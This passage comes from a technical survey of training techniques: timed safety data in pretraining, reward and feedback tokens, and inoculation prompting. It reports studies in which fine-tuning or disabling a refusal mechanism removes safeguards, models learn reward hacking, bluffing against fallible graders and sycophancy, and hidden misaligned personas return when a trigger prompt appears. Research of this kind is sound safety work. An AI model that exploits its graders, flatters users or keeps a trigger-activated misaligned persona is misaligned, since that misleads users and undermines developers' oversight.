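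*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* varies when SafeLM's tags, rewritten text and refusals are introduced in training runs of 600 billion tokens. They were added after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the run, or never, and the models trained only on safe text until then. As described earlier, starting immediately was safest with the special search, while starting after 20 or 60 per cent was safest with ordinary decoding. The search relies on good estimates of the warning's probability, and starting early gives the model more practice at making them. Classifiers trained on the models' internal representations also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the interventions started early.

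Delaying the safety material didn't improve general ability. Average scores were 37.2 per cent for an immediate start, 36.7 and 35.6 for the two later starts, and 36.1 with safe text only. The later starts also included less safety material in total, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and quantity.

Li and colleagues suggest that adding verdicts to only a later part of the pretraining text might keep most of the benefit in larger models at a lower cost. They haven't tested this, but they base it on classification results, where models with verdicts only in post-training caught up quickly as model size increased.

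### Fine-tuning without restrictions

How well verdicts protect a model depends on who controls later training. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can mix a few of its own examples into the customer's data. Li and colleagues added about 30 such examples. They also started each answer with the marker that opens a verdict, to prompt the model to judge. With both measures, harmful requests succeeded 0 per cent of the time after benign fine-tuning and 7 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

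Someone who has the model's parameters can leave out both measures, and without them the rates rose to 20.75 per cent after benign fine-tuning and 79.5 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. The model had stopped writing verdicts, so nothing interrupted its answers. With hints added, the success rate after benign fine-tuning without safety examples still rose from 0 to 33.5 per cent.

Reflections had a similar weakness. After Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Early reflections did not clearly protect against this increase, although the models trained with them kept their lead on constitution following and the risk dilemmas. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the success rate back to about 2 per cent.

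The models also stopped refusing requests when the researchers disabled the internal mechanism behind refusal or changed the conversation format. The models trained with reflections lost the most resistance to attacks, but those that had reflections throughout training still made better choices on the values tests. The reflections seem to have had a more lasting effect on which actions a model prefers than on whether it refuses a request.

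Li and colleagues' largest model had 4 billion parameters, and Minder and colleagues' largest had 3 billion. StepFun's model was far larger and trained on more than 30 times as much text. The advantage of verdicts held at every size tested, from 135 million parameters up, and the advantage of early reflections was greater at the larger of the two sizes tested. Neither group followed its fine-tuning with the large-scale reinforcement learning that current assistants receive, and Minder and colleagues leave open whether persona binding would persist after it.

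## Reward and feedback tokens before and after an action

Reinforcement learning usually keeps the reward outside the model's input and uses it only to adjust the parameters. A developer can instead include the reward in the training sequence as a token, before or after the action it applies to.

### Asking for a return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer on recorded attempts at video games and simulated robot tasks. For each step t of an attempt, they added up all the rewards from that step to the end:

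R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

This sum is the return. It is known only once the attempt is over, but they wrote it into the record before each action:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here sₜ is the state, such as the image on the screen, and aₜ is the action. The loss covers only the actions, so the model learns what players did in a given state when they went on to earn a given return.

To use the model, a developer writes in the desired return and lets the model act. If the target is 100 and the first action earns 10, the program writes 90 before the next action, and so on. The model imitates the attempts that ended with the requested return rather than searching for good actions.

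One small example used random walks on a network, where each step has a reward of −1 until the walk reaches a goal. None of the walks was an expert demonstration, but some happened to be short. The researchers got the shortest paths by asking for the highest plausible return at every node.

They also tested the method on four Atari games, using 1 per cent of the play recorded from an earlier system. In the table, a score of 100 matches a professional player. Plain imitation uses the same network without returns, and CQL is a standard reinforcement learning method for recorded data.

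| Game | Decision Transformer | Plain imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Most of the advantage over imitation comes from Breakout, where scores varied widely between training runs.

Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best 10 per cent of the data, which is like filtering out bad text. On robot tasks with plenty of data, this did as well as return conditioning, averaging 56.7 against 56.1 for return conditioning. On Breakout, where data were scarce, it scored only 28.5. The model evidently learned something useful from poor attempts when there were few good ones.

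### Rewards recorded after the action

If a record lists the state, then the action, then the reward, the model can't use a reward to choose the action that led to it. It learns to predict what reward an action will get. It can also use that reward when choosing later actions, so it can learn from one attempt what to try in the next.

A program can still get good actions from such a model by proposing several, reading the predicted reward for each, and choosing the one with the highest prediction. This takes more computation than writing a target reward before the action, but it has an advantage when rewards depend on luck, as the lottery example below shows.

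Chen and colleagues tested reward prediction in a game where the player must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door in the third. A version of their model that also predicted returns revised its estimate of success as the game went on, and its attention concentrated on the moments when the player picked up the key or reached the door.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, combined prediction with conditioning. Their sequence has the order observation, return, action, reward, and the model learns to predict the last three. It can therefore estimate which returns are realistic in the current situation before it acts, and nobody has to choose a target for each game. Left alone, it would often predict a mediocre return, because much of the recorded play was mediocre. The researchers therefore raised the log-probability of each possible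 return R by an amount that grows with R:

log p(R | sequence so far) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest possible returns, and κ was 10. The model picks a return from this adjusted distribution, then an action to match it. A return that is almost impossible in the current situation stays unlikely even after the increase.

One model with 200 million parameters played 41 Atari games at 126 per cent of human level, compared with an average of 101 per cent for the play it learned from. It beat plain imitation in 31 of the games. As with the Decision Transformer, keeping the poor play in the training data helped. The researchers had the resources for only one training run, so the results don't show how much chance contributed.

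### Reward tokens for language

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, applied return conditioning to text. They wanted to make GPT-2 Large less toxic, and repeated three steps:

1. The model continues a large set of prompts, and Perspective API scores the results.
2. A program sorts all the texts collected so far by score and divides them into five equal groups, each with its own reward token.
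3. The model trains on the texts, with the group's token in front of the prompt and a penalty for straying from the original model's probabilities.

From the second round on, the model writes new texts with the top group's token before every prompt. The new texts tend to score higher than the old ones, so the score needed to enter the top group rises.

The researchers compared Quark with PPO, then the leading reinforcement learning method for language models, and with DExperts, an earlier way of steering a model as it generates text. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. It also gives perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a larger model.

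| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0 | 11.3 |
| DExperts | 12.8 | 32.4 |
| PPO | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5 | 12.5 |

Perspective API supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. On these prompts, human raters judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12 per cent of comparisons, PPO's less toxic in another 12 per cent, and the rest ties. On story prompts, which neither method was trained on, they preferred Quark's text in 15 per cent of comparisons and PPO's in 8 per cent.

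The low-reward groups were useful in Quark too. Training on the top group alone cut the toxic share to 1.4 per cent, but perplexity rose to 21.9 and the variety of word pairs fell by almost half. Using more groups also lowered toxicity but slightly reduced fluency. Prabhumoye and colleagues had found the opposite with exact toxicity scores, perhaps because many of their scores were rare, whereas Quark's groups are all the same size.

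These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards, and a comparison with PPO as it was used in 2022 doesn't show how reward tokens would perform against today's reinforcement learning.

### Good and bad answers in one sequence

A control token describes one answer at a time. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) instead puts two answers to the same question in one sequence, each after a label such as "Bad:" or "Good:". The model learns to write the second answer with the first answer and its label in context, so it can learn what makes one better than the other. The loss covers the answers but not the labels. When the trained model is used, the only label in the prompt is the positive one.

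The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that people had compared. Then 75 raters compared its output with the output of models trained in other ways. The table gives the share of comparisons each side won, averaged over the rating criteria. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, here with PPO.

| Compared with | Task | Chain of Hindsight won (%) | Other method won (%) |
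|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers | Summaries | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| One label and one answer | Summaries | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| RLHF | Summaries | 45.3 | 30.8 |
| One label and one answer | Dialogue | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| RLHF | Dialogue | 36.9 | 23.4 |

The comparison with the method that uses one label and one answer is the most informative about sequence design, because both methods put a label before the answer. It suggests that seeing the two answers together during training helped, even though the model saw no bad answer during testing.

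The two answers are often similar, so the model could lower its loss by copying from the first. To discourage this, the researchers randomly hid up to 5 per cent of the earlier tokens. The method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning in small models and overtook it only as model size increased. Fuller wording, such as "a good summary", made little difference. Raters comparing the results with those from the plain labels called a tie about three-quarters of the time.

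### Written feedback in front of the answer

A score discards the reasons for it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, kept the reasons by putting a written review before the question and training the model to produce the answer that had received it. Their target follows from Bayes' rule:

p(answer | question, praise) ∝ p(answer | question) × p(praise | question, answer)

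The last factor can't directly guide the writing of an answer, because a reviewer needs a finished answer to review. A model trained with the review before the answer learns to approximate the whole product of the factors one token at a time.

They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. In the first stage, the model trained on right and wrong answers to the same problems, each with its review. In the second, they put praise before new problems, had the model answer them, and had the reviewer assess the answers. The model then trained on each answer with the review it received, so an answer the reviewer didn't praise wasn't labeled as praised.

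| Training | Average on five mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.4 |
| Review in front, first stage | 28.8 |
| Review in front, both stages | 38.7 |
| GRPO, with scores from the same reviewer | 38.4 |
| Review after the answer | 9.1 |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. Written reviews worked about as well as GRPO, but only after the second stage, in which the model learned from its own new answers.

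The last row is a rare comparison of different positions for the same kind of feedback. The model practised writing reviews of given answers, and became much worse at mathematics. Position alone doesn't explain the drop, because the model practised reviewing answers instead of solving problems. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to the reviews being short, and note that this kind of training can work with detailed ones. Zhang and colleagues' critiques, which made answers safer, were much more detailed.

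The reviews placed before the answers strongly affected the trained model. On one test, it scored 68.5 per cent after a positive review and 17.1 per cent after a negative one, compared with 63.8 per cent for the original model. When the review mentioned superfluous code, 74.3 per cent of the answers contained code.

### Self-assessment after the answer

In *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed the reward after the answer. They trained models to write their reasoning and answer, then a special marker, then an assessment of the answer and a prediction of its reward. In use, generation stops at the marker, so the assessment adds no computation.

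Training combines three tasks. The model imitates correct solutions. It also imitates assessments written by GPT-4.1, with the loss masked on the answers. The researchers kept wrong answers in this second set as long as GPT-4.1 had judged them correctly. Finally, the model writes whole sequences of its own and learns from them by reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct answer, for the right format, and for an accurate prediction:

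consistency reward = 1 − |predicted reward − true reward|

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters had these average scores:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 64.5 |
| Both at once | 64.9 |
| Both at once, with an assessment after the answer | 65.9 |
| Full method without the consistency reward | 66.1 |
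| Full method without imitating assessments | 67.0 |
| Full method | 67.9 |

The second row is the fairest baseline, and the gain over it is three points. On MathQA, another set of math problems, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.2 points over imitation followed by reinforcement learning, but the other two models hardly changed. On StrategyQA, which tests multi-step reasoning, the gains were 4.4 to 4.8 points, but the test had only about 230 questions, so each gain amounts to about ten or eleven answers.

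The reinforcement learning stage adds up the rewards and applies the total to the whole sequence, so the consistency reward also directly changes the probability of the answer's tokens. An ordinary suffix label in pretraining has no such direct effect. The gains therefore don't show that predicting a reward improves the answer before it through the hidden states alone.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a similar scheme in midtraining. The model first imitates a teacher's verdicts on text it has generated. Later, it receives a reward of 1 for a verdict that matches the true label, 0 for one that doesn't, and a small penalty for giving no proper verdict.

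### Rewards that depend on luck

Suppose action A gives a return of 10 or −10 with equal chance, and action B always gives 5. The data contain each action 500 times, so about 250 records show A with a return of 10, about 250 show A with −10, and 500 show B with 5. A model trained with the return placed before the action will respond to requests as follows.

| Requested return | Action | Average return received |
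|---|---|---|
| −10 | A | 0 |
| 5 | B | 5 |
| 10 | A | 0 |

In this example, requesting a higher return leads to a lower one. Every record with a return of 10 shows action A, so the model correctly predicts A when given that return. But those records include only the times when A was lucky, and choosing A again doesn't reproduce the luck. More data or a larger model won't fix this.

A model trained with the reward after the action doesn't have this problem. It learns that A returns 10 half the time and −10 the other half, so a program that averages its predictions gets 0 for A and 5 for B. The problem comes from choosing an action by p(action | return) instead of by its average return.

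Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) demonstrated the failure in *You Can't Count on Luck*, using a similar game with two gambles and a safe action that always gives a reward of 1. They compared return conditioning with CQL and with their own fix, ESPER. The best possible average is 1 in every row.

| Task | Return in front | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
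| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER labels each attempt with the average return of its group instead of its own return. It groups attempts by what the player did, and trains the grouping to carry no information about how chance events turned out. In the lottery, every record of A would get the label 0 and every record of B the label 5, so a request for 5, now the highest label, selects B.

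Luck matters less where actions have predictable results. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) considers attempts of H steps, where each step has a reward between 0 and 1 and at most an ε chance of an unexpected result. If at least a share α of the recorded attempts from the same start earned the requested return, the average return falls short of the request by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². With ε at 0.001 and 10 steps, this bound is 0.4 if half of the attempts earned the requested return. If only one in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10.

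Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that if attempts either succeed or fail, imitating only the successful ones can't lower the success rate. It can still lower the average return if success is defined badly. In the lottery, defining success as a return of 10 raises the success rate from 25 to 50 per cent but lowers the average return from 2.5 to 0. If success means a return of at least 5, the successful records are 500 of B and 250 of A, and imitating them raises the average to 3.3. Russo warns that return thresholds can favour the wrong goal in this way.

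The guarantee also allows very slow progress. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time and the other 50.5 per cent. One round of imitating successes, starting from an even mix, closes only 1 per cent of the gap to always choosing the better option.

### Noisy graders and graders that can be fooled

Russo points out that writing text involves no luck of this kind, since adding a chosen token always has the same result, but luck can still affect the reward. Suppose a careful answer always gets 7 out of 10, and a confident bluff gets 9 the one time in five that the grader misses the error and 2 otherwise. If these are the only kinds of answer, a model asked for a 9 will bluff every time and average 3.4.

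Averaging several independent grades before writing the token would fix this, because most bluffs would then get a label well below 7. Averaging wouldn't help if the grader gave bluffs a 9 every time, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the same scores would then reinforce bluffing too. Fixing that requires a better grader, such as a program that checks the final answer.

These predictions come from the arithmetic, and none of the language experiments above tested them by varying the grader's noise. Luo and colleagues did observe a related failure, in which training amplified the reviewer's preference for concise answers. When the praise placed before the problems mentioned conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer gave them positive feedback, and training made the next answers shorter still. Removing comments about length from the praise stopped the decline in length.

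Written feedback can also be wrong in ways a score can't. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained to act on critiques may learn to follow incorrect ones.

### Requests above the best recorded reward

According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), developers generally set a Decision Transformer's first target return above the highest return theoretically possible. Chen and colleagues reported that on Seaquest, targets higher than any return in the training data sometimes led to better play than the data contained.

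Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the effect of requesting a return higher than any in the data depends on the network. A simple network that reads only the current state and the target return matched its targets up to about the best return in the data. Above that, its performance could drop sharply, especially when most of the data were poor. The Decision Transformer's performance held steady. The researchers suspected that its attention was ignoring the unfamiliar return tokens, so they merged each return with its state into one token that the model couldn't skip. Performance then fell quickly when the requested return was outside the data. A model may therefore cope with an extreme request by ignoring it.

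Their fix gives high-return attempts more weight and trains the simple network to keep taking the same good actions when the target is artificially raised. It improved the simple network's results by 18 per cent. Weighting the attempts improved the Decision Transformer's results by 8 per cent.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) argues that requesting a return is safe only if the data contain attempts that achieved it. A safe request therefore can't produce a better result than the best recorded attempt, and the model can't join the good first half of one attempt to the good second half of another. However, Lee and colleagues' model did beat its best recorded scores in several games. It chooses a new return at every step, which may let it switch from one kind of play to another.

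The language methods mostly avoid this problem because the labels they ask for describe texts that already exist. Quark's top token marks the best fifth of the texts so far, and Luo and colleagues take the praise they use from reviews of real answers. A developer who trained on scores up to 7 and then asked for a 10 would still have the problem.

### Whether models learn to attend to the score

The experiments support the claim that models can learn which answers go with a given score or review and act accordingly. Luo and colleagues' model answered far worse after a negative review, and Fei and colleagues' models learned to predict their own rewards with a consistency of about 0.9 out of 1. A visible reward token might also teach a model to care about being scored, but these experiments don't show that.

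Neither result shows that a model seeks high scores. When the reward comes before the action, the model is trained to imitate whatever earned that reward, whether the score was high or low. The preference for high scores comes from the developer, who asks for them. In Luo and colleagues' second stage, the reviewer's scores for the model rose less than they did under GRPO, although accuracy was about the same. They take this as a sign that their method is less prone to exploiting the reviewer, but they didn't test for exploitation directly.

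Predicting the reward after the answer could carry a different risk. To predict a flawed grader accurately, a model has to learn the grader's mistakes, and reinforcement learning could then teach it to exploit them. This is conjecture. Fei and colleagues rewarded correct answers and proper format, which a program can check, so their graders made few mistakes for a model to learn. To test the idea directly, researchers could train two models on the same answers, one with a flawed grader's scores and one with those scores shuffled, and count how often each model exploits the flaw.

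## What the model does when the label is missing

People don't start their questions to an assistant with "Good." or a web address. If every training text starts with a label, the training loss never covers unlabeled text, which is what the model will get from users. In the insult example, the model learns one rate of insults after "Good." and another after "Bad.", but no term in the loss determines the rate when there is no label.

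This gap is a fault in pretraining, which is why MeCo ends with a cooldown, but it can be useful in fine-tuning. Because the model already has default behaviours before fine-tuning, a developer may be able to train it on labelled text that shows an unwanted trait and have the trait appear only after the label.

### Why a prefix absorbs a trait

Suppose a share f of the training texts show a trait, and the model gives the trait probability p in that context. By the same arithmetic as in the insult example, the average push on the trait's score is proportional to

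f(1 − p) − (1 − f)p = f − p

Suppose all the answers in a fine-tuning set are rude, so f is 1, and the model would otherwise be rude 2 per cent of the time (the numbers are invented). Without a prefix, the push starts at 0.98. If the instruction "Be rude." raises p to 0.90 before any training, the push starts at only 0.10. The model then learns much less rudeness from the training, though some of it will still carry over to ordinary conversations because the model uses the same parameters with and without the instruction.

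A meaningless prefix lacks this advantage. But if it comes before every rude answer, the model can still lower its loss by learning to be rude after that prefix rather than in general.

### Conditional fine-tuning

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, studied this effect with topics instead of values. If all N documents in a collection share a property c, such as being about medicine, their average log-probability splits in two:

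(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ) = (1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | c) + log p(c)

Raising the last term helps with every document at once, so ordinary fine-tuning quickly teaches a model to expect medicine in every context. Putting c in front of each document and masking the loss on c removes that term.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 18 medical textbooks (25.7 million tokens) and put the sentence "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook." in front of each document. They left the sentence out when they used the model. The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning. The change in predictions is a KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every token the same probability.

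| Measure | Model size | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the sentence in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient before training | 7 billion | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| Size of the gradient before training | 13 billion | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| Change in predictions on general web text | 7 billion | 0.082 | 0.036 |
| Change in predictions on general web text | 13 billion | 0.116 | 0.071 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much more likely to complete "The text is about" with a medical topic, but fine-tuning with the sentence in front of the text hardly changed that probability. The model still learned the medical content. Beyond roughly the first hundred tokens of a document, its loss on the textbooks fell as far as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its best score on an anatomy quiz was similar.

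Naming the subject sometimes helped only a little. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on 13 textbooks one after another, its scores on earlier subjects fell by an average of 2.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.3 points with a sentence naming each subject.

A random string of letters and digits protected the model's predictions on general text about as well as the sentence did. Before training, the string made "CPU" more probable and "bone" less probable. After training, it made medical words more probable, so the model had learned to associate medicine with an unrelated prefix.

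### Asking for the unwanted trait

In October 2025 two groups applied the idea to bad behaviour and called it inoculation prompting. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics questions, all written in capital letters. When the training examples began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish.", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, often still in capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When only the Spanish examples had the instruction, it reliably answered in French.

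They also tested emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour caused by three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code, which the instruction hadn't mentioned.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used smaller open models and four kinds of flawed data in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title.

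| Training data | What the instruction asked for | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Code written to pass only the visible test | Code that works only on that test | More correct code, less cheating |
| Restaurant scores that are high whenever a review mentions ambiance | Higher scores for such reviews | Most of the lost accuracy recovered |
| Praise for users whose answers are always right | Treat the user's answer as correct | Less agreement with wrong answers |
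| Persuasive but abusive Reddit replies | A mean reply | Less harassment, slightly more persuasion |

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports later experiments in which a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3 per cent to 0.2–0.3 per cent in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

### Which instructions work

In Tan and colleagues' insecure-code test, a general instruction to be evil and a specific one about subtle errors in code both worked. An instruction worded almost the same as the specific one but without the mention of errors didn't work, and neither did a meaningless string. Wichers and colleagues also found that unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English.", did much worse than relevant ones.

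The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct." reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave more protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, none of the instructions drew out any cheating from the original model, so this measure was no help in choosing among them.

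A project participant, commenting on the online post *Inoculation prompting*, suggests that the instruction works by making the model behave worse than the training data. That would make p larger than f in the formula above, so the push would be negative and training would make the trait less likely.

The failure of meaningless strings seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' result. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, reran seven of the inoculation experiments and found that irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about honey, suppressed some traits in most of the seven. In one set of experiments, the suppression grew with the amount of training data, which may explain why a random string worked with millions of tokens of textbooks. But in the Spanish test, irrelevant sentences made the traits spread more.

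A fixed instruction also often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Replacing it with thousands of paraphrases usually brought the wanted trait back, but in most experiments the unwanted trait returned too. The experiments used fairly weak models and one training run per condition, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

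Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit flaws in its grader, which is called reward hacking, and this can lead to broader misbehaviour. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that inoculation prompting reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning similar to that used for Anthropic's products, and the company began using the method to train Claude. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) adds that Anthropic used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

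The Anthropic researchers used the same instruction when the model produced its answers and when it learned from them. In a variant, they added an instruction permitting hacking to finished transcripts and fine-tuned a model on them. That model still misbehaved, especially when it acted as an agent.

*Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general instructions worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed specific ones for fine-tuning. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model generates the misbehaviour with the instruction in its context, and the instruction has usually helped to cause it. In fine-tuning the answers come from elsewhere, and a vague instruction may not make a particular trick any more likely.

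### Whether the trait is gone or hidden

A model that learns to misbehave after a prefix may still misbehave when someone supplies that prefix or something like it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions that were written in an unusual format and had answers matching Hitler's biography. When a question used the same format after training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time.

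They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name in at most 1 per cent of answers. With it, the rate was close to 100 per cent, far above the rate for models trained without inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so 90 per cent of the time in some models and never in others. After training with a differently worded inoculation, a much narrower range of instructions triggered the persona, so these rates aren't typical of every inoculation.

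Models inoculated against insecure code also misbehaved under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the more strongly a prompt brings the trait back, the closer the model's hidden states under that prompt are to those under the training instruction. Prompts that produce similar hidden states may therefore seem different to a human reader, as an instruction and its opposite would.

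Africa and Holmes provide the most direct evidence of hiding. They used a specially trained new token as the instruction and deleted it after fine-tuning. When they put the token back, the trait returned.

One reply to this objection is that the trigger is weaker in conditions closer to Anthropic's. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for false answers, and then put the same instruction in front of unrelated questions.

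| Model | Source of the training answers | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | 21.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, not reasoning | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with its reasoning removed | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with its reasoning kept | 3.1 |

When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, harmless and opposite instructions no longer triggered any misbehaviour. But training on its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

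The instruction doesn't always bring out the trait. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some of the protection remained when the instruction was present. In Wichers and colleagues' tests, inoculation made two of six models more willing to follow requests for the bad behaviour, but the model trained on abusive replies became less abusive when asked to be mean.

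Misalignment can also stay hidden without an added prefix. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in ordinary use, but 22.3 per cent of the time when asked to format its answer as a Python string. The code format had become a cue for misaligned answers. With inoculation, developers at least know one cue to test, although they don't know all the others.

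### Training without the label

The obvious remedy is to leave the label off some of the training text, often called label dropout. Korbak and colleagues left it off 1 per cent of their sentences, and Fan and colleagues left it off 10 per cent of their text. For value labels, it matters which text goes unlabelled. The table shows the remedies applied to the insult example, assuming the model learns each frequency exactly.

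| Treatment | Insult rate in use (%) |
|---|---|
| Label in front of every text, none in use | Not determined |
| Label left off a random share of texts | 5.9 |
| Label left off good texts only | 1 |
| Final stretch of unlabelled, unfiltered text | 5.9 |
| Final stretch of unlabelled good text | 1 |
| "Good." in front of every request | 1 |

When labels are dropped at random during training, the model learns to write unlabelled text, including insults, as if there had never been labels. If only good texts go unlabelled, it learns to treat a missing label as meaning "good".

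In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in fine-tuning. In their six experiments, 95 per cent of the examples had the inoculation instruction and showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as historical background in dangerous sports advice. The other 5 per cent showed only the wanted trait and had varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted one. The researchers repeated these clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training.

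This method reduced the unwanted trait more than inoculating every example did in every experiment, and on average it preserved more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples helped, but plain inoculation with the same repetition did worse, so the varied prompts also helped. Repeating the 5 per cent of examples that were clean suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as leaving 25 or 50 per cent clean without repetition.

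Bad examples left unlabelled by mistake substantially increased the unwanted trait, while clean examples given the instruction by mistake did little harm. A developer should therefore leave the label off only when the classifier is confident that the text is good.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also weakened the trigger by putting clean answers after the instruction in up to half of the inoculated examples. The unwanted trait then appeared less often after the instruction, roughly in proportion to the share of clean answers, but it didn't disappear.

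Dropout doesn't guarantee good results on short prompts, since Higuchi and colleagues' models failed on them even though half of their training sentences had no label. If all unlabelled text is good, a model has less to infer from the prompt, but nobody has tested whether this solves the problem for value labels.

A final unlabelled stretch, like MeCo's cooldown, needs clean text only at the end of training, but it can also leave a hidden trait behind. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers nearly vanished in ordinary use, but when the prompt resembled the code data the rate was 0.41 per cent, about ten times as high as in ordinary use. Even that rate is low, so the final stretch had removed most of the misalignment as well as hiding some of it.

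### Controlling the label in use

A developer can also supply the label by putting a fixed good label in front of every request and blocking the bad one, as Korbak and colleagues did. The model then works in a context it was trained on. The label has to get its meaning from training and keep working through long conversations and hostile prompts. Wichers and colleagues added a safety instruction at use time to models trained without inoculation, and it generally helped less than inoculation did.

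*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also keeps labels in use. It labels training examples by how their answers were evaluated. The aim is for a model trained under weak oversight to behave well when the label indicates stronger oversight. So far, the method has been tested in only two small experiments.

With inoculation, the developer wants to keep the label out of use, so ordinary English is a poor choice because anyone can type it. Africa and Holmes instead trained a new token to represent a trait, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait and keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then fine-tuned the model with the token as the instruction, mixing in clean examples as Dymkiewicz and colleagues had, and deleted the token.

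When training used an English instruction, typing that instruction later made 12 to 32 per cent of answers misaligned in the tests where the comparison was informative. When training used the new token instead, typing the English instruction made at most 8 per cent misaligned. The token had to be taught its meaning, because an untrained token that started as a copy of "thing" left a trigger that users could set off by typing "thing".

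An automated search using the model's parameters found prompts that got past the protection and partly restored the trait in two of three models. Inoculation also failed on harassment and on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, which appeared without any trigger. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* notes that the model must not only stop agreeing but also give the right answer, which inoculation rarely taught models to do.

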